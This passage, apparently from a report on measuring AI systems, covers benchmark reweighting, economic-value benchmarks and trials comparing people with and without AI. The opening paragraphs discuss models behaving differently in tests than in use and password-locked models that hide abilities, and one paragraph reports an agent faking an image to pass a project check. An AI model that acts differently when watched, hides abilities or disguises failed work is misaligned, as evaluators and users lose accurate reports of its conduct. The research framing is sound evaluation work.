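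Running the same test more times can't reveal whether a model behaves differently in tests than in use. If one model always does something in tests and never in use, and another does it half the time in both, an average over equal numbers of test-like and ordinary cases gives 50% for each. The tester has to score the two kinds of case separately and compare the results, using the same model version and scoring rule. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest asking people to tell the two kinds of case apart, then removing one cue at a time to see which cues affect the model's behaviour.

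A difference between how a model behaves in tests and in use affects some claims more than others. "The model solved this task in the test" remains true of that test, but "The model solves 70% of such tasks in use" becomes less certain. "The model does this harmful thing less than 10% of the time in use" is most at risk of being false, because the test may suppress the behaviour it is meant to detect.

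The method requires a realistic version of each task, which sometimes can't be built. A competition problem, for example, may have no counterpart in ordinary use. Vishwarupe and colleagues also applied their method only to published incidents and did not measure a differential themselves. Their argument about which claims to trust is sound, but the typical size of the differential is still unknown.

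Evaluators have also tried to check whether their elicitation methods would find a hidden ability. *The Elicitation Game* describes language models trained to reveal certain knowledge only when a password appears in the prompt. Researchers can then test which methods recover that knowledge. Because they know it is there, a failed attempt shows that the method missed it. However, an ability hidden on purpose may be easier or harder to recover than one that a model does not show for other reasons.

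### A test without an answer key

Some work, notably research, has no answer key or test suite. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers' original authors graded the results as conference reviewers would. The answers were not on the web, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

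The main agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from several companies. Each had six days, $3,000 of model usage, computing power for experiments and internet access. The researchers gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They criticised poorly chosen data, conclusions that did not follow from the evidence, and unclear writing.

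The agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered the engineering part of an earlier survey had expected an endless loop of errors. The agents' first ideas also resembled the authors' own. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them quickly, and settled on weaker ones. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but chose its method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the authors later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

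Both agents spent less than half of their model budget. Under METR's scheme, stopping with budget left is a spurious failure, which a tester should correct before drawing conclusions about ability. Kirgis and colleagues partly did this by repeating one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, in a loop that restarted the agent if it stopped early. This agent used up the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses. Its experiments were still too small and it made no new contribution, so early stopping alone doesn't explain the poor results.

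The other weaknesses are harder to classify. METR treats giving up on an approach too easily and pursuing a bad one for too long as a trade-off, because a prompt that corrects one can cause the other. Kirgis and colleagues told the agents to explore for longer, which didn't help. They also had another model, Claude Fable 5, revise the scaffold after the pilot runs, with little success. More reasoning effort did improve the literature review and the writing. These results make a simple fault in the set-up less likely, but a research team that spent months on a specialised scaffold might do better.

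The grading has weaknesses too. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had already chosen their own approaches to the questions, and were co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves without limit. Blind review avoids some of these problems but is unreliable. Two NeurIPS committees that judged the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Developers can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that reviewers accept.

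The study covered only two questions in five runs, two of them pilots, so it is good evidence of what these agents did with general-purpose scaffolds but weak evidence of the most that current models could do. Kirgis and colleagues also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research. They have released reviews, code and logs, except for the detailed material on the still-unpublished paper, so other researchers can check how they interpreted the failures and try to get better results.

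## When an organisation's tasks differ from the benchmark's

A careful test can still mislead a buyer if its mix of tasks differs from that of the buyer's own work. AI systems are better at some kinds of task than others, so an agent's average at work can be very different from its average on the test, as it was for the invented coding agent in the first section.

### When the published score is too high

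In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans models the difference between an organisation's tasks and a benchmark's. His main result is that a system's errors do an organisation more harm than the benchmark suggests exactly when the tasks it gives the system most often are those the system handles worst.

For each type of task t, let w_t be its share of the benchmark, v_t its share of the organisation's work, and e_t the system's error rate on it. The error rate at work minus the error rate on the benchmark is

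gap = Σ (v_t − w_t) · e_t

If the system were equally accurate on every type of task, the gap would be zero for any mix of tasks, because both sets of shares add up to one. The gap is positive when error rates are higher on the task types that are more common at work than in the benchmark.

Suppose a company is considering an agent for three kinds of office work. The agent summarises documents well, fills in spreadsheets fairly well, and usually fails to reconcile records from several systems.

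| Task type | Success rate | Share of benchmark | Share of company's work | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 95% | 50% | 20% | −0.30 × 5 = −1.5 points |
| Spreadsheets | 80% | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Reconciliations | 30% | 20% | 50% | 0.30 × 70 = 21 points |
| Overall | | 77.5% success | 58% success | 19.5 points |

The company's success rate is 19.5 points below the published score, although the agent is no worse at any type of task. A company whose work was 70% summaries, 20% spreadsheets and 10% reconciliations would get 85.5%, which is above the published score.

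In Gans's result, "most" has to mean most relative to the benchmark. If 60% of a company's work is summaries and 40% is reconciliations, the agent is best at the company's most common task, but its overall success rate is still only 69%. If a faulty reconciliation does ten times as much damage as a faulty summary, the company should multiply each error rate by the damage an error does before adding the results.

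The formula allows the gap to go either way, but *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, an earlier paper by Gans (2026), argues that it tends to go against the user. It compares a model's knowledge to a bridge whose pylons are the tasks the model has learned. The longer the span between two pylons, the riskier it is to cross. If a bridge has one span of 2 metres and one of 8, the average span is 5 metres. But a person walking across spends 80% of the distance on the longer span, so the average weighted by distance walked is 6.8 metres. If the safe limit is 6 metres, an engineer who uses the 5-metre average will approve the bridge, even though the walker's average is over the limit.

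A benchmark that gives every subject equal weight is like the engineer's average, which counts every span between pylons equally. In Gans's basic model, where the pylons are scattered at random, the walker's average, which weights each span by its length, is twice the engineer's. Adding pylons shortens the spans but leaves that ratio unchanged. Gans uses this to explain why surprising failures persist as scores improve.

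This argument assumes that models cover the largest areas of work least well. The opposite is also plausible, because developers have more examples of common tasks and more reason to train on them. An organisation therefore has to check whether the published score is too high for its own work.

### Reweighting a published score

Gans recommends that providers report performance by task category. A buyer can then multiply each success rate by that category's share of its own work and add up the results, as in the table above. The buyer can estimate the shares from its own records, for example by sorting last quarter's jobs into the same categories.

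Surveys can provide a rough check on an organisation's task mix. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed workers the ten most important tasks for their occupation and asked which ones they regularly did. The share of workers who did a task varied widely between tasks but stayed stable between survey waves, which suggests that an organisation doesn't need to remeasure its task mix constantly. But the survey measures how many workers do a task, not how long they spend on it, and a task that everyone does may take only a few minutes a week.

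Some publishers of benchmark results already make it easier to match scores to an organisation's tasks. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*, Artificial Analysis has introduced six indices for fields such as finance, law and medicine, each weighting skills by how often they occur in the industry. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* also lists the weight of every test in its general index, so a buyer who does no programming can remove the quarter of the index that measures coding. A firm's mix of tasks may still be far from its industry's average.

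Reweighting can change which product a company should buy. Suppose a rival agent succeeds on 99% of summaries, 90% of spreadsheets and 10% of reconciliations. It beats the first agent on the benchmark, by 78.5% to 77.5%, but would succeed on only 52% of the company's work, compared with 58% for the first agent.

Scores by type also help the company decide which work to give to an agent. If it uses the first agent only for summaries and spreadsheets, the agent succeeds on 86% of its tasks, and staff do the reconciliations themselves. Gans makes the same point about users in general, who can benefit from using a system for some tasks even if they would be right to reject it when they had to use it for everything. He also finds that checking the output adds most value when a system is almost good enough to use unchecked.

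Reweighting fails if the company does work that the benchmark doesn't cover. If the benchmark omits a quarter of the company's tasks and the agent succeeds on 58% of the rest, the agent's overall success rate could be anywhere from 43.5% to 68.5%. Common kinds of work can go untested for a long time. In 2025 the University of Sydney's *What are people actually doing with AI?* compared common uses of AI with the benchmarks that developers reported. Reviewing someone's work was the second most common use, but none of the benchmarks tested it.

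Tasks of the same type can also vary in difficulty. The agent's 30% success rate on reconciliations might be an average of 50% on short ones and 10% on long ones, in equal numbers. If 80% of the company's reconciliations are long, the agent succeeds on only 18% of them, and its overall success rate falls from 58% to 52%.

Reweighting also increases sampling error when the benchmark has few tasks of the type the company needs most. If the benchmark has 100 tasks, only 20 are reconciliations, and the standard error rises from about 3.4 points for the published 77.5% to about 5.6 points for the reweighted 58%. A buyer who cares mainly about one type of task would do better to write more tasks of that type.

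### Tests built from paid work

Another approach is to make the benchmark itself more like paid work. Three recent examples differ greatly in how they do this.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | GDPx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | OpenAI, which sells some of the models it tests | Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, which sells data and evaluation services to AI developers | SemiAnalysis, which sells subscriptions and research on the AI industry |
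| Source of tasks | Professionals wrote 1,320 tasks based on their work | Freelancers supplied 240 projects they had already completed | Fourteen specialist partners supplied tasks in eleven fields |
| Grading | Experts compare the model's work with a professional's | Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's | Success rate per attempt, over three attempts, with equal weight for each field |
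| Best result | 74% as good or better (February 2026) | 15.8% as good or better (mid-2026) | 12% (November 2026) |
| Main omissions | Finding the context, asking questions | Asking questions, and most work without a visual or audio result | Government, real estate and insurance |

OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) introduced GDPval to track how well models from OpenAI and other companies do economically valuable work. The tasks cover 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Epoch AI explains that OpenAI picked each sector's highest-earning occupations among those that people do mainly on a computer. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2026), in *GDPval*, report that the professionals who supplied the work had an average of 14 years' experience. Graders see two unlabelled documents, one by a model and one by a professional,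 and can declare a tie.

GDPval now does little to distinguish the best models. *The GDPval leaderboard* from Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers and has a competing benchmark, gives a top score of 79.9% on the 220 public tasks. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* rates models by comparing their outputs with each other, and puts Claude Fable 5.1, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5 within 11 points of one another. The margins of error are 18 to 24 points, and an 11-point lead means winning only about 52% of comparisons.

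The graders are another source of uncertainty. According to Under30CEO, a business website, SemiAnalysis says that human experts agreed with each other on only 71% of comparisons in a subset of GDPval. SemiAnalysis has a rival benchmark to promote, but it makes a fair point that GDPval's instructions contain everything the model needs, while finding that information is a large part of many jobs.

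*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares GDPval with the Remote Labor Index and with APEX-Agents, Mercor's benchmark of tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law. APEX-Agents puts the relevant documents among many irrelevant ones. In February 2026 the best model scored 30% on APEX-Agents and 74% on GDPval, although experts took an average of 2 hours on the APEX-Agents tasks and 7 hours on the GDPval tasks. Having to search through files may explain part of the difference in scores, but Mercor's experts also revised their tasks to make them harder for models, and the two benchmarks are graded differently. In all three benchmarks, the system gets a single set of instructions and can't ask the client to clarify them.

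The Remote Labor Index has the best claim to realism, because clients had already paid for the work. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the projects came from 358 verified freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total. According to Scale AI, the median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. But the index includes only projects that evaluators could judge by looking or listening, so it leans heavily towards design, video, audio and 3D modelling, and is a poor guide to how AI would perform on a law firm's tasks.

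In under eight months, scores on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% at launch to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Better models account for only part of this rise. Early runs had a one-hour limit. The latest runs allowed up to 24 hours, provided more than 30 professional applications, and used a second agent to criticise the work until it improved. Among models tested with the new set-up, Fable 5 succeeded on about 38 projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 20 and GPT-5.5 on 15. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because it costs more per token.

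The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge, which it adjusted to match human decisions on earlier models and then applied to two newer ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and the 3D model behind it was malformed. An evaluator could discover this only by opening the 3D file. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for tracking progress but not for estimating how much work an agent can do.

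In GDPx, which SemiAnalysis published on 2 November 2026, agents have to find the information themselves. One finance exercise simulates a private equity fund buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the agent has to find the facts in about 2,000 files. Under30CEO reports that nearly every model scored 0% in finance and law.

GDPx's headline figure weights its eleven fields equally, and no company divides its work that way. Claude Opus 5.5 led overall with 12%, but if it scored zero in finance and law, it would have averaged about 15% in the other nine fields. Opus 5.5 led in trading and in chip and hardware design, Gemini 4 Carbon in biology and software engineering, and GPT-6 Astra in materials science. On this evidence, a biology company that chose the overall leader would be choosing the wrong model. The benchmark also isn't a representative sample of the economy, because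 SemiAnalysis selected fields where it expects AI companies to earn money soonest.

GDPval has well-specified tasks and compares the output with a professional's, while GDPx has long, deliberately difficult tasks. Their results therefore don't show that AI can do 80% of office work, or only 12% of it. The most useful score for a company is the one for its field on the test closest to its own work.

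AI systems can be much better at some tasks than others and still improve gradually. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) used more than 60,000 ratings by experienced workers on over 6,000 text-based job tasks, and found that AI systems mostly improved gradually across many tasks at once. This is a reason to expect improvement even on the company tasks that AI systems currently do worst, but the study covers only work that language models can do in text, and a task type can improve steadily and remain far behind the others.

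### Do results on one test predict results on another?

Researchers often compare rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in its database. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

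These figures overstate how well one benchmark would help a buyer choose between current models. Some of the benchmarks cover models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test will rank a 2025 model above a 2019 one. Epoch AI warns that rankings may agree less when the models are close in age. The comparison by Desai and colleagues has the same weakness.

Results for agents are less consistent. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of six agent benchmarks in which the rank correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. It also describes a 149-team competition on AssetOpsBench, the industrial maintenance benchmark. The organisers ranked entries on public tasks and again on hidden ones. For planning, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.69 across 20 teams, and the average score fell by 11.3 points on the hidden tasks. For carrying out the plans, the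 correlation was −0.13 across 13 teams, but with so few teams the true value could be anywhere from −0.64 to 0.45.

Patel and colleagues propose judging leaderboards by predictive validity, meaning how well the ranking on one set of tasks predicts the ranking on another. They suggest three checks of increasing difficulty:

- Hold back a random part of the benchmark and see whether the ranking stays the same.
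- Rank the agents on all but one kind of equipment, such as chillers and compressors, then test them on the kind left out, such as hydraulic pumps.
- Reword the requests, rename the machines or add irrelevant details, and see whether the agents still succeed.

The check with a new kind of equipment comes closest to a buyer's problem, because the leaderboard doesn't include the buyer's tasks. Patel and colleagues also outline a score for individual agents, which starts from the average and subtracts penalties for unstable rankings and uneven results across tasks. They have not yet set the size of the penalties.

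The penalty for unevenness is questionable, because a company that can send each task to the agent that does it best may prefer an agent that is excellent at summaries and very bad at reconciliations to one that is mediocre at both. The proposal includes no new experiments, and its lead author also led the work on the benchmark it relies on. But Patel and colleagues state in advance which results would refute their proposal. For instance, they say ordinary leaderboards are good enough if rankings on familiar and unfamiliar tasks correlate at 0.85 or more on at least two of the three checks.

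A buyer can't tell from a ranking whether an agent will succeed at a particular new task. Knowing which features make a task hard would help. METR uses the time a skilled person needs, which predicts difficulty reasonably well for software but not on the Remote Labor Index, where agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took people longer. Agents still can't transcribe music, which a professional does quickly, but they can produce in minutes some digital art that takes a person hours. Time horizons measured on software tasks therefore shouldn't be applied to other kinds of work.

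Item response theory, which CAISI used for its combined ratings, estimates how hard a task is from the record of which systems passed it, without needing to know why the task is hard. It can't predict success on a task that no system has attempted, but a company that tests the same agent repeatedly builds up the record the method needs.

### Testing one's own agent repeatedly

Under30CEO advises companies to collect five real tasks and give each vendor the same messy files. Five tasks can reveal an obvious mismatch, but an agent that succeeds only half the time will pass at least four of the five about 19% of the time. A company needs dozens or hundreds of tasks for a useful estimate of an agent's success rate, and has to rerun them whenever the model, prompts or tools change.

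Running a full benchmark every time can be expensive, so Meta looked for a cheaper way to test an agent that answers its staff's questions about data. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) reports that the agent has tens of thousands of monthly users. The agent's main benchmark has 519 questions, written by Meta's analysts and graded automatically, and a full run takes about three hours. The study used 574 runs from 52 days of development, the first 287 to identify which questions were hard and the other 287 to test how closely part of the benchmark could reproduce the full score.

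They compared several ways of choosing the questions:

- Random sampling draws a new set each time.
- A fixed subset covers the whole range of difficulty. To choose 200 questions, She and Lin sorted all 519 by difficulty, divided them into 200 groups, and took the middle question from each.
- Adaptive testing chooses each question according to the answers so far, as some computerised exams do. The best version allowed for several separate abilities.
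- Caching skips questions that the agent has recently almost always passed or almost always failed, and reuses the old results.

| Questions run, out of 519 | Random sample | Fixed subset | Best adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.94 points | 2.65 points | 1.97 points |
| 200 | 1.79 points | 1.40 points | 1.03 points |

The figures are average errors in the estimated full score. Caching did worse than all of these for the same number of questions, with an average error of 7.4 points when it ran about a fifth of the benchmark. One likely reason is that a reused result doesn't reflect changes to the agent.

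Although adaptive testing was the most accurate, Meta adopted the fixed subsets because they are simpler to run. The subsets also worked for five other families of agents with the same difficulty estimates, and the results were stable even when She and Lin estimated difficulty from a single day of runs.

Most of the saving comes from running fewer questions, however a company chooses them. A random sample of 200 questions was only 0.4 points less accurate than the carefully chosen 200. A small company without hundreds of past runs could therefore start with a random sample and keep it for every later version, so it can compare versions question by question. It should still run the full set occasionally, in case developers have started tuning the agent to the sample.

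With an average error of 1.4 points, the subset can reveal a serious fault but can't show that a new version is one point better. That error is also only the distance from the full benchmark score. If users ask many questions of a kind the analysts never wrote, the subset will accurately reproduce a score that is wrong for those users. To guard against this, a company can label each question by type, count how often each type occurs in real requests, and reweight the results when the mix changes.

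## Trials that compare people with and without AI

Reweighting a benchmark to match a company's work gives a better idea of how often an agent will succeed there, but it doesn't show whether the staff will get more done. That depends on the system's usefulness, which researchers measure as uplift. For an outcome such as the share of cases that people get right,

uplift = average outcome with AI − average outcome without AI

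When the outcome is time, researchers usually report a percentage change. If a job takes 100 minutes without AI and 80 with it, the change is −20%.

A person cannot do the same job for the first time both with and without AI, so the uplift for one person on one job cannot be observed. A randomised trial instead estimates the average uplift by randomly assigning which jobs people do with AI. With enough jobs, the two groups will be about equally difficult, and the remaining difference in results comes from AI. If people decided for themselves, they would use AI on the jobs that suit it, and the comparison would partly measure their choice of jobs.

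A model's score alone does not measure how much better people do with the model than without it. A model that gets 90% of questions right is little help to people who would get 95% right on their own, while one that repairs only 40% of faults can save a programmer hours if good repairs are easy to recognise. Users can estimate how much AI helps them, but they have to imagine how they would have done without it.

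### Developers who felt faster and were slower

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first trial, which tested how well people predict how long their work will take with and without AI. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years and paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real tasks from their own project and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. AI was allowed on 136 tasks and not allowed on 110, and tasks averaged about two hours each. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

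METR randomised tasks instead of people, so each developer worked both with and without AI, and differences in skill between developers largely cancelled out. Fixing the list of tasks before randomising them also avoided a problem in earlier studies, which had counted lines of code or completed changes. AI can raise those counts by writing longer code or splitting work into smaller pieces, without anyone getting more done.

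The trial defines its effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

and S came out at +19%, with a 95% interval from +2% to +39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder, going by the developers' own forecasts, and a regression corrected for this.

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI therefore took about 119 with it. The developers had expected it to take 76, and after the study they believed it had taken 80. Economists and machine-learning researchers who read a description of the trial in advance predicted 61 and 62, respectively. The developers were fairly good at judging which tasks would take long (their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times), but they misjudged the effect of AI, and months of using it in the study hardly changed their estimate.

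Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their code very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project works. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. These explanations are tentative because the trial was too small to test them separately.

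The result applies to experts working on mature code they know well, and Becker and colleagues say that people starting new projects or working in unfamiliar code might gain a lot. The trial measured the effect of allowing AI, which differs from the effect of using it because developers didn't always use AI when they could. In the screen recordings METR analysed, they left it unused on 16.4% of the tasks where it was allowed. The effect of allowing AI is the relevant one for a manager deciding whether to buy the tools.

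### Why the follow-up is weak evidence

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, as many developers were starting to use agents such as Claude Code and Codex. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported results from 57 developers, 143 projects and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial.

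| Group | Change in time with AI allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Negative numbers mean that people worked faster with AI. Both later intervals include zero. Only 10 of the original 16 people returned, so part of the change from +19% to −18% could come from who agreed to take part again.

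METR calls the data very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. The problems don't all push the estimate the same way:

| Problem | Likely effect on the measured time saving |
|---|---|
| Some developers refused to do half their work without AI, so the keenest users stayed out | Too small |
| 30% to 50% of developers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI | Too small |
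| METR cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to accept the AI-free condition | Too small |
| Some developers left AI-free tasks unfinished, and one finished none of them | Probably too small, if they dropped the slowest tasks |
| Developers worked on something else while agents ran, and found it hard to report their hours | Either way |
| The quality of the finished work differed between conditions | Either way |
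| Some developers chose tasks that suit agents | Too large as a measure of value |

Suppose a developer has nine ordinary tasks, each taking 2 hours without AI and 1.9 with it, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. One participant told METR about avoiding tasks like the last one. If the developer submits only the nine ordinary tasks, the measured saving is 5%. Over all ten, the total falls from 38 hours to about 19, a saving of about 50%. A regression on the logarithm of time, the kind METR used in its first trial, gives short and long tasks equal weight and would give an estimate of about 24% on all ten tasks. METR says selection seems to affect only a minority of tasks, which limits the bias, but a few very large savings can still make a big difference.

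TFD (2026), an independent analyst, used the data METR released to try to estimate how much of the speed-up the experiment had missed. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* found a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where the developer had expected to save at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who gained most. If half of the tasks and developers were missing and resembled these high gainers, the overall speed-up would be about 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to lean towards a large effect and doesn't present 20% as a best guess. It could still be too low, since the tasks people refused to submit may be unlike those they submitted.

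METR thinks AI probably sped up developers more in early 2026 than in early 2025. This is reasonable, because the main biases understate the time AI saves and the estimates had already shifted from a slowdown to a speedup. The evidence does not show how much more AI sped them up.

### Other ways to run the comparison

One of six alternatives METR lists to its design is to run shorter, more intensive trials at higher pay, so that people keep to their assigned condition. This would probably reduce refusals, and METR's experience with the pay cut indirectly supports this. But short trials are less suited to tasks that take weeks, and paying people to give up AI gets more expensive the more they rely on it.

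Another option is to randomise developers instead of tasks, so that each developer uses AI for everything or for nothing. People could no longer hold back particular tasks, but more of them would refuse to take part, because the AI-free group would have to give up AI completely. The estimate would also be less precise. With 57 developers, each group would have fewer than 30 people, and differences in skill could easily hide an effect of 10% or 20%.

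Fixed-task trials give everyone the same task. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked programmers to build a simple web server in JavaScript. Those with GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, finished in 56% less time. Participants in such a trial can't hold back tasks, but the result depends heavily on which task is chosen. Becker and colleagues object that a basic web server is unlike most software work and similar to much of the code in models' training data.

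METR has since tried a fixed-task design that doesn't require anyone to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned them to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot on one easily scored task, and it measured the newer model's benefit over the older one, not the benefit of either over working without AI.

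The LessWrong post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests reusing records of how long people took on tasks before they had AI, such as the times METR collected for its time horizons. These would provide a comparison group without asking anyone to give up AI. But the two groups would contain different people working under different conditions, and the tasks would have to be absent from the models' training data.

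METR also plans to keep building tests of agents working alone and to study records of ordinary use. Neither requires people to work without AI, so both avoid the refusals. However, tests of agents alone don't measure how people perform with AI, and records of ordinary use have no randomly assigned group working without it. The remaining alternative is to ask people carefully designed questions about how much AI helps them.

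### Faster at which tasks?

Any measure of uplift depends on the list of tasks, and people change their list once they have AI. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) therefore separates three quantities:

- Uplift on old tasks is how many times faster someone could do the work they did before AI.
- Uplift on new tasks is how many times longer the work they do now would take without AI.
- Uplift in value is how much more their work is worth after they have rearranged their time.

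In METR's example, an engineer splits an eight-hour day evenly between writing documents and writing code changes. Without AI, each document or code change takes an hour. AI halves the time for a code change and doesn't change the time for a document. Before AI, the engineer did four of each in a day. The same work now takes six hours, so the uplift on old tasks is 8 ÷ 6, or +33%. With AI, the engineer fills the day with four documents and eight code changes. Those would have taken 12 hours before, so the uplift on new tasks is 12 ÷ 8, or +50%.

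The uplift in value lies between the uplift on old tasks and the uplift on new tasks. It is at least as large as the uplift on old tasks because the engineer could have done more of the old mix, and would change the mix only for something better. It is no larger than the uplift on new tasks because an engineer with a 12-hour day and no AI would have had a better use for the time than the new mix. If the value of a day is the square root of the product of documents and code changes, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 41%.

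The gap between the three figures widens as AI saves more time. If a code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, the figures become +67% on old tasks, +124% in value and +200% on new tasks. All three are correct, but someone promoting AI tools would naturally quote the +200%.

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, give the mathematical conditions. In terms of time, with x₀ and x₁ the old and new amounts of each task and t₀ and t₁ the hours each takes without and with AI,

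uplift on old tasks = Σ t₀x₀ ÷ Σ t₁x₀  and  uplift on new tasks = Σ t₀x₁ ÷ Σ t₁x₁

The ranking holds if people divide their time to get the most value, and if doing twice as much of every task doubles that value. METR adds that people must know how much AI helps with each task. The developers in the first trial did not know this, and the ranking can reverse if people move their time to tasks where AI only seems to help.

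Cunningham and Whitfill call work that someone does only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task". One of them began using Claude Code to build personal apps that would each once have taken months. The time saving is enormous, but he had never bothered to build such apps before, which suggests that they were not worth much to him. The 20-hour task in the earlier example may be similar. If the developer would have skipped it without AI, the 18 hours saved greatly overstate the value AI added. The follow-up trial can therefore underestimate time savings by much more than it underestimates value.

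Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while three differently worded questions about the value of the work gave medians between 1.4 and 2 times. The theory predicts a larger gain in speed than in value, because the speed question covers the tasks people do now. METR had expected a larger gap between the two.

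The survey can't show whether its respondents' answers are accurate. On one question, the median respondent recalled an uplift of 1.3 times for March 2025 and reported 2 times for March 2026. The 2025 figure matches what developers in METR's first trial expected, which was a 24% time saving, or an uplift of about 1.3 times, but their measured speed with AI was 0.84 times their speed without it. The survey may still be right about its own respondents, who are a different group.

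Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the sample leans towards those with strong views. METR closely read seven responses that claimed at least a tenfold gain. In the two cases where it could see public results of the work, it was confident that the person had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. METR suggests asking managers instead, since they may judge the value of other people's work more soberly than workers judge their own.

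Informal polls deserve even less weight. Infobae's news report *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes polls in which Anthropic employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR, which reviewed the company's data that autumn, called this very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort. One person's gain also may not become the company's. Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) found that gains in coding did not fully reach software output across 718 firms.

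### Medical advice for the public

Trials outside software can also show at what stage people lose the benefit of a capable model. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations they might face at home. Participants chose one of five responses, ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they suspected. The trial randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

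Three doctors had agreed on the right response to each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. When given the full scenarios directly, the models on average named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right response less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing a response, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

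| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the whole scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Much of the loss happened before the models gave any advice. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's opening message left out necessary information. The models then suggested about 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were right, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. Of two people who described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

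The scoring may exaggerate the gap in naming conditions. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, and participants named only 1.3 on average, so a model that listed more would have had an advantage. The gap in choosing a response, where everyone gave one answer, is much smaller. Participants were also only imagining their symptoms, and people who were really ill might describe them better, or panic and describe them worse.

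Tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. For some conditions, the models scored over 80% on licensing-exam questions, but fewer than 20% of their users gave correct answers. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients did better than the human participants, and their success at naming the right condition in each scenario was unrelated to people's success.

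### Novices in a biology laboratory

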